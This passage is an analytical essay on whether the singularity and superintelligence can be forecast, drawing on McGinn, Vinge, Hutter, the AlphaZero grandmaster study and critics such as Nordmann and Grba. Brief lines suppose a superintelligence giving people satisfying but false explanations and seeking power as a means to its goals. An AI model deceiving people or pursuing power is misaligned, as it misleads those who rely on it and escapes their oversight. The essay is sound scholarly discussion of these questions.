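The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposing view its best-known form in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. The theory might still be true, and another kind of mind might find it easy. McGinn pointed out that monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and humans things that monkeys can't. He saw no reason to expect that humans alone would have no limits.

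McGinn's main example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He argued that introspection acquaints us with our experiences but not with the brain, whereas our senses acquaint us with the brain but not with the experiences in it. If we reason from what we perceive of the brain, we only arrive at more physical properties of the same sort. We therefore have no way to reach the property that links the two, though he thinks it exists and isn't miraculous.

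McGinn's general point about animals is stronger than his example of consciousness. It's reasonable to suspect that an evolved brain has limits. But to show that a particular theory lies beyond them, McGinn has to know what concepts humans are able to form. Physicists already have a precise concept of a quantum state, though nobody has seen anything that behaves like one. Our failure to explain consciousness so far is only weak evidence that we never will.

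Leitl also wrote, on 22 July 1998, that insects perceive and represent vastly more than viroids, which are tiny infectious strands of RNA. He asked whether it wasn't presumptuous to think that similar increases could never take another mind past the "bipedal ape". Sullivan replied that it was no more presumptuous than thinking that nobody will invent a programming language able to compute things that existing ones can't.

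They were talking about different abilities. There seems to be a limit to what any system can compute, even with unlimited time and memory, and ordinary computers fall short of it only because their time and memory are finite. But there is no known limit, apart from physical ones, to how much a mind can perceive or consider at once. Someone who can keep only a few ideas in mind may be able to check each step of an argument without ever seeing how the steps fit together, so the kind of increase Leitl described could matter a great deal for understanding.

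Leitl went too far when he said that if he could understand a superintelligence, either it would not be a superintelligence or he would be its peer. His argument is similar to Yampolskiy's proof about prediction. It fails because following an idea is much easier than having it. Students learn Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems every year, but few of them could have discovered the proofs in 1931.

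The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry think McGinn conflates two senses of "understanding". In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), they argue that people might be able to represent the correct answer to a question even if it never makes intuitive sense to them. For example, physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions but still disagree about what it implies about the world.

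With the physicist Taner Edis, they developed the idea in *The End of Science?* (2020), which distinguishes the limits of a bare brain from those of a brain with "scaffolding", such as notation, instruments, computers and other people. For instance, nobody can picture a space with ten dimensions. But anyone who has learned some algebra can calculate the distance between two points in it from

d² = Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

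where the sum runs over the ten coordinates of the points x and y. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis add that people can keep combining such aids in new ways. They therefore ask anyone who thinks a mystery is permanent to show that no combination of aids would bring us closer to solving it.

Hardly anyone could meet that demand, so confident claims of cognitive closure look premature. But the claim that humans can understand any mind is just as sweeping, and the fact that nobody has found a limit doesn't prove it. It's also unclear who understands something when a person relies mostly on scaffolding to understand it. In 1998 Hanson argued that even if one person can cope with only so much complexity, humanity as a whole faces no such limit, because groups already understand things that no single member does. In a discussion that September (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Sullivan mentioned having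 heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel.

This shared kind of understanding is often enough for a forecaster. An airline can plan next year's flights without employing anyone who understands the whole aircraft. But many people together can build and repair a 747 because its designers divided it into parts that one person or team can handle. A superintelligence might not be divisible in this way.

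### Whose horizon?

Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher who also commented on Vinge's idea, thought that any claim about prediction has to specify who is predicting, which quantities they are estimating and how far ahead. He preferred the phrase "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands, can be crossed at many points and always stays out of reach. He thought most people no longer had a useful model of how technology and society were changing, so faster change would leave them about as confused as before. But he thought large research organizations might come to understand the whole system better than anyone previously had.

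This is a helpful correction, because "humans" includes both someone guessing about superintelligence in 1998 and a team of specialists who have spent thirty years studying slightly weaker minds. The specialists could understand a mind that the guesser had no chance of understanding. Michael Lorrey, another member of the Extropians list, concluded that the singularity is always in the future, because people will become more intelligent and see further ahead as they approach it.

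On 19 September Vinge agreed that a person who becomes greater than human would see a horizon, but he still preferred the word "singularity". He told Finney and colleagues that the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, which is more than the human mind has had to adapt to before. In his view, "horizon" also suggests that the traveller remains the same person. One could call a child an enhanced embryo, but he thought the change too great for that to be a natural description. He expected minds built like distributed computer systems to challenge the idea of a lasting self in equally strange ways.

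Vinge's objection matters for forecasting because the horizon recedes only for those who advance toward it. Even if a greatly altered descendant of ours finds the world of 2098 easy to understand, that doesn't help someone who has to make a decision about it today.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, worked out how different the same events could look from inside and outside. He imagined a society of software minds that design faster computers and then run on them. Suppose they need two years of their own time to double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months. The total is

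2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so their speed would become infinite after four years if nothing stopped them. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this, but computers could become enormously faster before they did.

If their entire virtual world speeds up with them, the minds inside won't notice any change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. In the idealized case, they live through an endless future in four calendar years. To people outside, the activity soon becomes too fast to follow. They can record it and play it back slowly, but if the minds live a thousand times faster than humans, one day's recording takes almost three years to watch. Eventually the observers can measure only coarse properties, such as heat, and Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they see with intelligence. In his 1998 reply, Vinge similarly allowed that people might take a superhuman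 creation for "just another force of nature".

Hutter supports this conclusion with information theory. An efficient society would have good reason to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random noise. However, this doesn't show that the contents are beyond human concepts. A compressed cookbook also looks like noise until someone opens it with the right program. The observers lack both the program and the time, and a helpful insider could give them the program.

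Hutter does consider insiders who slow down to talk. He thinks this would work only for a while, since a human brain can take in only so much. People could add hardware to their brains, but the artificial part would gradually do more of the thinking until the biological part was no longer needed. Like Vinge, he ends up with a listener who understands but may no longer be human.

He also distinguishes speed from intelligence. In noughts and crosses, people can learn a perfect strategy, so a machine can play faster but not better. If intelligence in general has an upper limit and humans are already fairly near it, outsiders could understand a superintelligence by watching it in slow motion. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed a measure that scores every agent between 0 and 1 by how well it would do on average across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Hutter's theoretical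 agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. Nobody knows where humans fall on this scale. Hutter doubts that we are near the top but says he can't rule it out.

Sullivan's claim that greater minds differ from us only in speed and memory is therefore still a guess. But Hutter thinks some general features of such a society may be predictable, such as the success of agents that compete for computing power.

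### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers can now test whether people can learn from systems that outperform them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that humans didn't already have and tried to teach them to four of the world's leading grandmasters. *PNAS* published the work in 2025.

When AlphaZero's network assesses a position, it produces a list, z, of thousands of intermediate numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, v, and measured how strongly a position showed the concept by the sum v·z. For each position, they searched for a v with as little total weight as possible that scored AlphaZero's preferred line of play higher, at every step, than worse lines it had considered. To find concepts that the preferred line avoided, they looked for a v that scored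 it lower. They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, to focus on concepts it had learned late.

This produced many candidates, some of which were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. So for each one, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the weaker network could learn it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Networks trained on the concept positions improved much more than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

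The researchers next checked whether the surviving concepts were new to humans. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then compared how accurately the internal patterns from each set reconstructed each concept. They rejected any concept that the human games explained at least as well, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every thousand candidates passed both tests.

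The grandmasters, who included former world champions, tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to examples and then tried again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and keep playing on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings start. AlphaZero moves its queen instead, planning to regroup its pieces on the other side. The players' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans. Schut and colleagues suspect that humans miss these plans because training has taught them which ideas normally belong in which positions.

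This is good evidence that a system can be far better than any human at something and still use ideas that humans can learn. A defender of cognitive closure can't assume that whatever makes a machine superhuman also makes it incomprehensible. The grandmasters learned from examples, so people may be able to learn an idea from a machine before anyone can put it into words.

The experiment can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were easy to teach. They discarded 97.6% of the candidates, but a candidate could fail for many reasons other than being too hard for humans, so that figure doesn't estimate how much people can't understand. Their method also misses any concept that the network doesn't represent as a simple weighted sum. The sample of four players was small, and they may have found the machine's moves more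 often by copying a pattern without knowing why it works. Part of AlphaZero's advantage is also sheer calculation, which a grandmaster can't acquire by learning a concept.

Some chess endings, however, seem to be beyond human understanding. Computers have solved all endings with up to seven pieces by working backwards from checkmate, and some take more than 500 moves to win with perfect play. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a win of more than 200 moves and thought a grandmaster understood it no better than a beginner. The program's success doesn't show that it understood the ending, because it just looked up the fastest win. There may be no simpler reason why those moves work, in which case people aren't missing a concept that a better mind could grasp.

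### Checking a proof and understanding it

Mathematicians face a similar problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-produced mathematics manuscripts, some with machine-checked proofs. To check a proof by machine, someone writes it in a formal language, and a fairly small program confirms that each step follows from fixed rules. A mathematician who trusts the program then only has to check that the formal statement means what it should, although this can be difficult if the definitions are new. He can then be nearly certain that the theorem is true without following the proof.

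Many mathematicians want more than that. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. The proof was controversial for years. William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought mathematicians wanted to understand why it was true, and the computer's work didn't help them do that.

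Checking a proof by machine can help people understand it. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a German mathematician who had won the Fields Medal, asked for help checking one of his theorems because he wasn't completely sure of the proof. Within about six months, volunteers had verified the part that worried him most. Scholze said the process had shown him what made the argument work. But he and the volunteers had to discuss every difficult step, whereas a mathematician who receives a finished proof from a machine can skip that work. An AI-written proof could pass a machine check whether it contains an idea that people can extract and teach, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, or resembles the endings that Krabbé found meaningless.

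Proofs and chess moves are unusually easy to judge because everyone agrees in advance what counts as a valid step or a win. People can test a superhuman answer, and their own grasp of it, against that standard. No such standard exists for a plan to reorganize an economy. AlphaZero also has no goals outside chess and no reason to mislead a student, whereas a superintelligence with aims of its own might benefit from giving people a satisfying but false explanation.

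Also, the grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero only because it already existed. In 2015, two years before DeepMind announced it, nobody could have worked out its new ideas by thinking hard about future chess programs, though anyone who had followed computer chess could have predicted that the best program of 2017 would beat every human player.

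## The case that such speculation misleads or distracts

Even a forecaster who does better than an ancestor would have done can do harm. People may trust the forecast too much, or spend time and money on it that they needed for something else.

### Leitl's mirage

Leitl made the first complaint in his reply to Hanson on 21 July 1998. He thought it was dangerous to assume that anyone can usefully survey decades of dramatic growth, because this creates a "mirage" of being able to plan sensibly. He found most past predictions ludicrous. A few had been more or less accurate, but people at the time couldn't tell which, and he didn't think his own contemporaries could either. If banking and art disappear, he wrote, an expert on food webs or artificial life would be a better guide than a banker or an artist, but still totally unreliable.

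Illusory foresight is dangerous only if a false plan is worse than no plan, which it sometimes is. In the early 1970s, public utilities in Washington State expected demand for electricity to keep doubling about every ten years, and their joint agency set out to build five nuclear power stations. Demand grew much more slowly and costs rose sharply. The agency finished one station, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. It would have lost far less by planning a few years at a time. But its mistake was to rely on one forecast. It could have kept looking decades ahead and still avoided the disaster by taking slower growth seriously and building fewer stations at first.

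Leitl preferred to plan within a "shrinking window of predictability", using the near-term models he had already called for. People would look as far ahead as their models allowed, act, and then look again.

However, a driver in fog is safe only if he can stop within the distance he can see, and institutions are slow to stop or turn. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose systems that the original proposal lacked. If progress speeds up, near-term models will cover a shorter period, but legislators may need just as long to pass a law. They would eventually have to start work on problems that those models don't yet cover. Leitl himself feared that his method would not help him much.

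### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, criticized ethicists who debate the future of nanotechnology and human enhancement. He argued that they often start with an "if" about a possible technology and end with a "then" that needs attention now, forgetting along the way that the technology is only a possibility.

One of his examples is immortality. It is reasonable to say that if we could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. But people can move from there to claiming that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

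Suppose the technology has a 1% chance of arriving, and the consequence has a 90% chance of following if it does. The chance that both happen is 0.9%, but someone who forgets the "if" reasons as though it were 90%.

Nordmann thought people often drop the "if" from a prediction by extending a trend. He quoted the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which help paralysed patients communicate. In 2002 patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and four years later 40, or about five letters. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", according to the minutes, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020.

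It isn't clear what a similar rate would be. If patients' speed had kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, they would have reached about 170 bits, or roughly 22 letters, a minute by 2020. If it had kept growing twentyfold every four years, they would have overtaken natural speech in about 2013.

Nordmann doubted that the trend would lead to speech at all, because patients had to concentrate hard to send each bit and scientists knew too little about how thoughts relate to brain processes. In 2023 two Californian teams used brain implants to turn patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The teams decoded the signals that control the speech muscles, so they didn't need to locate thoughts. The date the workshop predicted was too early, but Nordmann had overlooked a way around the obstacle.

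He contrasted these debates with the one about global warming, in which people first established that the trend was real or at least highly plausible and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. But people do plan for a warmer world, sometimes very far ahead. In 2008 a Dutch government commission advised preparing for a rise in sea level of 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100 and two to four metres by 2200. Engineers can use these ranges, wide as they are, because scientists derived them from physical models of the oceans and ice, whereas nobody has a comparable model of superintelligence.

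Nordmann also argued that some questions about enhanced humans make no sense. He thought we can't imagine ourselves as anything other than what we are, so we pick out single traits, such as memory or lifespan, and ask for more of them. He saw no standpoint from which to judge whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi. This is a serious difficulty for judging how good posthuman lives would be, but much less of a problem for predicting whether there will still be humans.

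A year later Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, turned to the singularity itself and denied that technological progress was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Over the same years, child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress than she had, most of it in computing. He also argued that experts let extravagant claims pass because, in projects that combine many disciplines, they have to take each other's claims on trust and they all want to believe that their contributions will add up to something wonderful.

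The example of his grandmother's life is a fair objection to predicting a singularity by extending a curve of general progress. It doesn't answer Good's argument, which requires only a machine that can design better machines. One of the essay's online readers pointed out that accelerating technology would support the case for a singularity but isn't necessary for one.

### What attention costs

In his 2007 paper, Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not squander on incredible futures. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read minds, doctors were already using electrodes deep in the brain to treat tremor and severe depression. Switching these devices on or off could immediately change a patient's movements or mood, and Nordmann thought they deserved the attention more.

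The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a milder view in a 2008 blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. Researchers in his field learn that when a problem looks hopeless, they should look for an easier one they would have to solve first anyway. He thought there was relatively little worth saying about the singularity, given how little anyone knew, and that others were already saying it well. A few people could reasonably spend their lives on it, just as a few should worry about asteroids, but everyone else then had less need to do so.

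How many people should work on the problem depends partly on how soon it might arise. Aaronson said that if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that powered flight still looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away. In 2022 Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. That is consistent with his earlier argument if easier questions had become tractable by then.

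In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments, involving more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether attention to distant dangers reduces concern about present ones. People who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that public concern isn't a fixed quantity. But ethicists' time and research budgets are limited, so Nordmann could still be right that speculation diverts them from present problems.

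The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. She thought people should direct their efforts to whatever is most valuable, and that a sufficiently terrible outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely. For example, if an event would kill a billion people, cutting its probability from 1% to 0.9% saves a million lives on average. She also argued that if ethicists refused to discuss speculative possibilities, science would have to advance without ethical guidance.

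Roache is right that a low probability alone is not a good reason to ignore something. But her argument also requires some reason to think preparation will help. In the example, if preparation is just as likely to raise the probability to 1.1% as to lower it, it saves nobody on average. Astronomers can track asteroids years in advance, and in 2022 NASA changed one's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. People who worry about superintelligence have much less evidence about which measures would work.

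*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can also bring out values and raise questions that people would otherwise overlook.

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, also thinks speculation has a place, as long as people are clear about what sort of knowledge it contains and don't call it applied ethics. He calls this work "explorative philosophy", which includes interpreting people's visions of the future. Nordmann drew on Grunwald's earlier idea of "vision assessment" and proposed asking what can be learned about the present from such visions. For instance, biomedical researchers who think of cells as factories with breakable machinery may be changing how people see themselves, even if nobody ever builds a robot to repair a cell.

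This is a sensible way to study visions without having to believe them, but studying why people fear a superintelligence won't show whether it would be dangerous.

### The charge of faith

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued in *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012) that people who believe in the singularity do so on faith. They compared it with the miracles of Christianity. Their argument is roughly:

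1. The singularity would be a momentous event that nobody has observed and that is distant in time, as miracles are.
2. Belief in such an event is rational only if there is a good argument or good empirical evidence for it.
3. Believers in the singularity have neither.
4. Therefore they believe in it on faith.

They concluded only that people had no rational basis for believing the singularity will happen, not that it won't. This is a good objection to anyone who is certain it will. It has less force against someone who puts the probability at 20%, since he doesn't need a proof, only reasons that make 20% more defensible than 2%. People who are sure the singularity won't happen need reasons too.

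In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea, the science-fiction writer David Brin described the singularity as the latest in a series of hopes that knowledge or technology would transform human life, including Marxism, eugenics and the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter. He noticed that such hopes often come with contempt for ordinary society. Yet he also thought a singularity was very likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is a reason to want one but not evidence that it will happen.

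People who call the future unknowable can face the same charge. In remarks that Broderick relayed to the symposium, Sandberg complained that many discussions ended as soon as somebody said nothing after the singularity could be predicted. He compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry by appealing to God's will, and thought it made people feel helpless.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) defended the debate against people who dismissed it as a cult or a fantasy. He thought critics often attacked film plots, ridiculing the idea of robots that hate people, when most serious writers worried about machines that would be indifferent to people. The word "singularity" caused further confusion because some writers meant superintelligent machines and others meant humans who had enhanced themselves.

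Eden also argued that the risk from AI is essentially like the risk from any powerful technology. He compared proposals for AI safety with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for experiments combining DNA from different organisms. But he mentioned a study that found the two cases differed in an important way, because the scientists at Asilomar were mostly dealing with immediate risks, whereas human-level AI still seemed at least fifteen years away.

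These are good reasons to let the debate continue, though they don't establish that any particular forecast is right. Eden's account also contains a tension. He compared the arrival of superintelligence to an event horizon beyond which we can't foresee events, but he also said the danger would come from indifference rather than malevolence. If he has good reason to believe that, we can foresee something about what happens after superintelligence arrives.

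### Who gains from speculation

Another criticism is that speculation serves the companies that build AI. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, calls speculative AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". He thinks nobody can calibrate predictions about superintelligence, because its arrival would be unique and we have no precise definition of intelligence. He argues that companies benefit from these predictions anyway, because when they warn of existential danger, they can add that only leading companies with strong internal controls, such as themselves, should be licensed to develop the most advanced systems.

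Grba also objects to some of the remedies. In 2019 Bostrom discussed a surveillance system that could stop anyone from using a catastrophic technology. Every citizen would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials could intervene if they saw something suspicious. Grba fears that authoritarian governments could use such ideas.

The concern about remedies is serious. People who think that human survival is at stake may accept almost any measure to protect it, so they could do great damage if they have overestimated the danger. The point about motives is weaker. A company that sells fire insurance gains when people fear fires, but the risk of fire is still real. AI companies also have reasons to play down the dangers of their products, so we can't infer from their interests whether their warnings are exaggerated.

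Grba sees no reason to think that software designed for one goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require that, because an agent might seek power only as a means to its original goal. Grba also reports that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave about $413 million in grants to study AI risks between 2012 and 2024. If such research is a distraction, it has been a fairly cheap one, since these grants average about $32 million a year, a tiny amount compared with what companies spend on building AI.

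In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adapt. If they are right, drastic policies designed to control superintelligence could make things much worse. For instance, restricting advanced AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to a wide range of shocks. They also want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as an important goal.

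Narayanan and Kapoor usefully ask what a policy would do if its supporters were wrong about the future. Some measures, such as better protection against cyberattacks, would help whether AI develops slowly or quickly. Policies that would prevent a disaster in one future but cause harm in another are harder to decide on, because we need some idea of how likely each future is. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change is itself a forecast, and people should give it a probability like any other.

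### Whether ignorance is a reason to wait

A sceptic can accept Bostrom's point that the strong unknowability claim leaves us no reason to steer the singularity, and still want to delay it so that people have more good years first. Leitl's short-range planning could help improve those years.

Someone who thinks we know a little might still prefer to leave the big decisions to people or machines who will know more. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that we can leave many problems to more capable AI, but they argue that some choices can't wait. If a small group uses AI to seize power, for example, better advice may come too late to undo it. They also think people should prepare to decide how to treat digital minds and who may claim resources in space. Rivals may find it easier to agree on how to share those resources before they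 know who will reach them first.

*Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, discusses decisions of this sort and distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. Suppose you help somebody across the road and delay a driver by a few seconds. The delay might change when he conceives a child, and so which child is born, with effects that continue for centuries. But you have no more reason to expect those effects to be good than bad, so you can ignore them and consider only what you can foresee. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness.

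In complex cluelessness, you have real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Giving people bed nets that protect them from malaria saves lives, but it may also affect population growth, and there are arguments both that this would be good in the long run and that it would be bad. Greaves thinks you can't assume that these effects cancel out.

Waiting has unforeseeable consequences too, so neither kind of ignorance is a reason to wait. If our cluelessness about the distant effects of preparing and of waiting is simple, we should choose by their nearer effects, including what preparation costs. If it is complex, we have reasons to prepare and reasons to wait, and not knowing how to weigh them doesn't justify waiting.

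The case for waiting is stronger if we expect to learn more in time to use it. Suppose governments must choose between two systems of property rights in space, one of which would turn out far better. If they choose now, they have a 50% chance of picking the right one. If they wait, they will have a 90% chance, unless somebody has already seized the resources, in which case the worse system will be permanent. If s is the probability that the choice stays open, waiting gives them a 0.9s chance of success, which beats 50% only if s is above about 56%.

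The answer changes if the system that emerges when governments fail to choose is as likely to be the right one as their guess today. Then waiting can't lower their chance of success, and it may raise it. To know which case they are in, governments need to predict how long the choice will stay open, whether they will know more before it closes, and what will happen if they miss it.

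## The case for scenarios and stories that do not claim to forecast

People who must decide whether to act now or wait may only need to recognise where events are heading early enough to respond, not to forecast them. Vinge thought scenarios could help with this. A scenario is a detailed course of events that someone presents as possible, without claiming that it is likely.

### Scenarios that contradict one another

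In his 1998 reply, Vinge wrote that his conjectures and scenarios were inconsistent with one another, which he considered natural for scenarios. He didn't know what would happen, but he thought playing with plausible scenarios was fun and could suggest "symptoms to watch for" and the safest strategies.

Two contradictory scenarios can both be useful, although two contradictory forecasts can't both be correct. Futures that end very differently often start to differ much earlier, so comparing the scenarios can show which early signs to look for. Similarly, a doctor who can't choose between two diagnoses may order a test whose result would differ between them.

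In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) warned an audience of computer specialists against trusting an extrapolated trend, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. He advised them to work out several credible scenarios, watch for symptoms of each and admit that the scenarios won't cover every surprise. He mentioned oil prices as an example. In the early 1970s, planners at Shell worked out a scenario in which exporting countries forced the price of oil up sharply. The company's managers had therefore at least considered this before it happened in 1973, though one famous success doesn't show how often the method works.

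Vinge's scenarios for the talk were a permanent failure of all computers, a levelling-off of hardware and software, the singularity, and a world in which computers enforce every law. He argued that all computers could fail permanently because almost everything now depends on semiconductors. He therefore wanted to encourage hobbyists who build things without them. Following this advice takes few resources and doesn't require believing that the computers will fail.

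In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described a future in which he was wrong and, by 2040, elderly nerds wander around their retirement homes asking where the singularity is. He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he said he was very proud of the talk because people with an idea about the future should also explain plausibly how it might fail. This is useful because believers who do it know which news should change their minds.

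### Porter's matrix

Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen commentators in 1998, proposed a way to find scenarios that nobody had thought of. He would gather all the existing ones, including those in which the singularity never happens, and list the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption would be treated as the answer to a question, and each question would become one axis of a grid. Every known scenario would fall into a cell, and an empty cell would represent a kind of future that nobody has worked out.

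For example, a small grid might combine two questions: whether there will be a single dominant superintelligence or many, and how long the transition will take. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours. Each cell below gives a sign that would favour that scenario.

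| | One dominant superintelligence | Many superintelligences |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft takeoff** | One developer's lead grows with each generation of systems | Rival developers keep matching each other's systems within months |
| **Hard takeoff** | Small changes to a secret system cause sudden leaps in ability, and its owner controls most of the suitable computers | Small changes cause sudden leaps in ability, and rivals can copy the method at once on computers they already own |

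The signs of a hard takeoff are less useful. Vinge thought it might come without obvious warning, like an avalanche, so people who see no sudden leaps can't conclude that they are safe.

The grid doesn't include probabilities, and giving each cell 25% would repeat the mistake in Clemmensen's uniform distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives a soft takeoff a 70% chance and expects many superintelligences in 80% of soft takeoffs but 30% of hard ones. The top row then gets 14% and 56%, and the bottom row 21% and 9%.

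Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 cells, so a full matrix quickly becomes unmanageable. Vinge pointed out that scenario planners often do better with three or four scenarios. He still found Porter's "spreadsheet" attractive for the singularity, and joked that a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell.

### A bet about software

Vinge worked out one symptom in detail. He asked readers to imagine that it is 2050, nobody has built even a human-level machine, and they have to explain why this was obvious all along. His favourite explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to the counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

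E = k log₂ H,

where k is a constant. If H rises from 2²⁰ to 2⁴⁰, the hardware becomes about a million times more powerful but the software only twice as effective. Vinge wasn't claiming that this was true, and he called his own statement of it "a bungle" because he had no measure of effectiveness.

If hardware keeps doubling every two years, then under the formula software gains the same amount of effectiveness every two years, so the formula alone doesn't imply stagnation. In later talks, Vinge adds the missing step, in which customers stop demanding better hardware because nobody can write software that takes advantage of it, and manufacturers slow down as a result. Research that needs better computers then stalls too.

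In this scenario, large software projects keep failing spectacularly. Vinge also expected some failures on the way to a singularity, so he preferred to watch how people built large systems. If they continued to use deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to use non-deterministic, biological methods on very powerful hardware, a singularity was probably coming. Within ten or fifteen years, the most powerful systems might then be best described in animal terms. He thought people would accept such systems even where lives were at stake, because the systems would be more reliable for very large tasks and because people had trusted their lives to animals before.

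The strongest AI systems of 2026 fit the second description fairly well. They are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge numbers of adjustable weights. Instead of writing rules for answering questions, engineers start with random weights and train the network to predict text by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. They then train it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. The system usually picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. In his USENIX talk, Vinge listed neural nets among the biological models and foresaw "programming as an exercise in training/teaching". Researchers now study finished networks somewhat as biologists study organisms, and in 2025 a team at Anthropic called one such study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

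The change came later than Vinge guessed, since his fifteen years ended in 2013, when large neural networks had only just begun to produce striking results. It is also incomplete, because engineers still write conventional programs to run the training, and AI systems produce a great deal of ordinary code. Vinge allowed for this mixture in his 2005 talk. He expected some programs to have mathematical proofs of correctness, others to suit normal engineering, and the largest to have specifications so vague that customers could only recognise success when they saw it. A program meant to help with almost any request fits this last description.

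This counts strongly against the stagnation Vinge described, because people have clearly found ways to use more powerful hardware. It doesn't refute the logarithmic relationship, though, because researchers have found that each further cut in a network's prediction errors by a similar proportion takes several times as much computing power as the last. Companies have kept improving their systems partly by spending far more on them.

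How far the sign should raise the probability of a singularity depends on how likely it was to appear anyway. Suppose biological methods had a 90% chance of taking over if a singularity was coming and a 45% chance if it wasn't, since trained networks might become very useful and then level off. Someone who started at 50% should then move to

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5) ≈ 67%.

Vinge proposed other symptoms, including lasting technological unemployment and research groups that are no longer short of skilled people. By October 2026, no country had lasting mass unemployment caused by technology.

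Symptoms can also mislead. In his 1993 essay, Vinge thought hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s if machines never woke up. Processor clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, and someone tracking only clock speeds could have concluded that the singularity would not happen. But manufacturers switched to many processors in parallel, a possibility Sandberg had raised in 1998, and neural networks run very well on such machines.

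All these signs appear before superintelligence does, so they help forecast the period that Clemmensen already thought worth forecasting. They bear on the later period only indirectly. For instance, evidence that there will be many superintelligences would make Hanson's model of competition in space more relevant. In 2005 Vinge introduced his notes on software after the singularity with "A tadpole speculates on wetlands management", and said that such speculation goes beyond futurology into fantasy.

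### Superhuman minds kept at a distance

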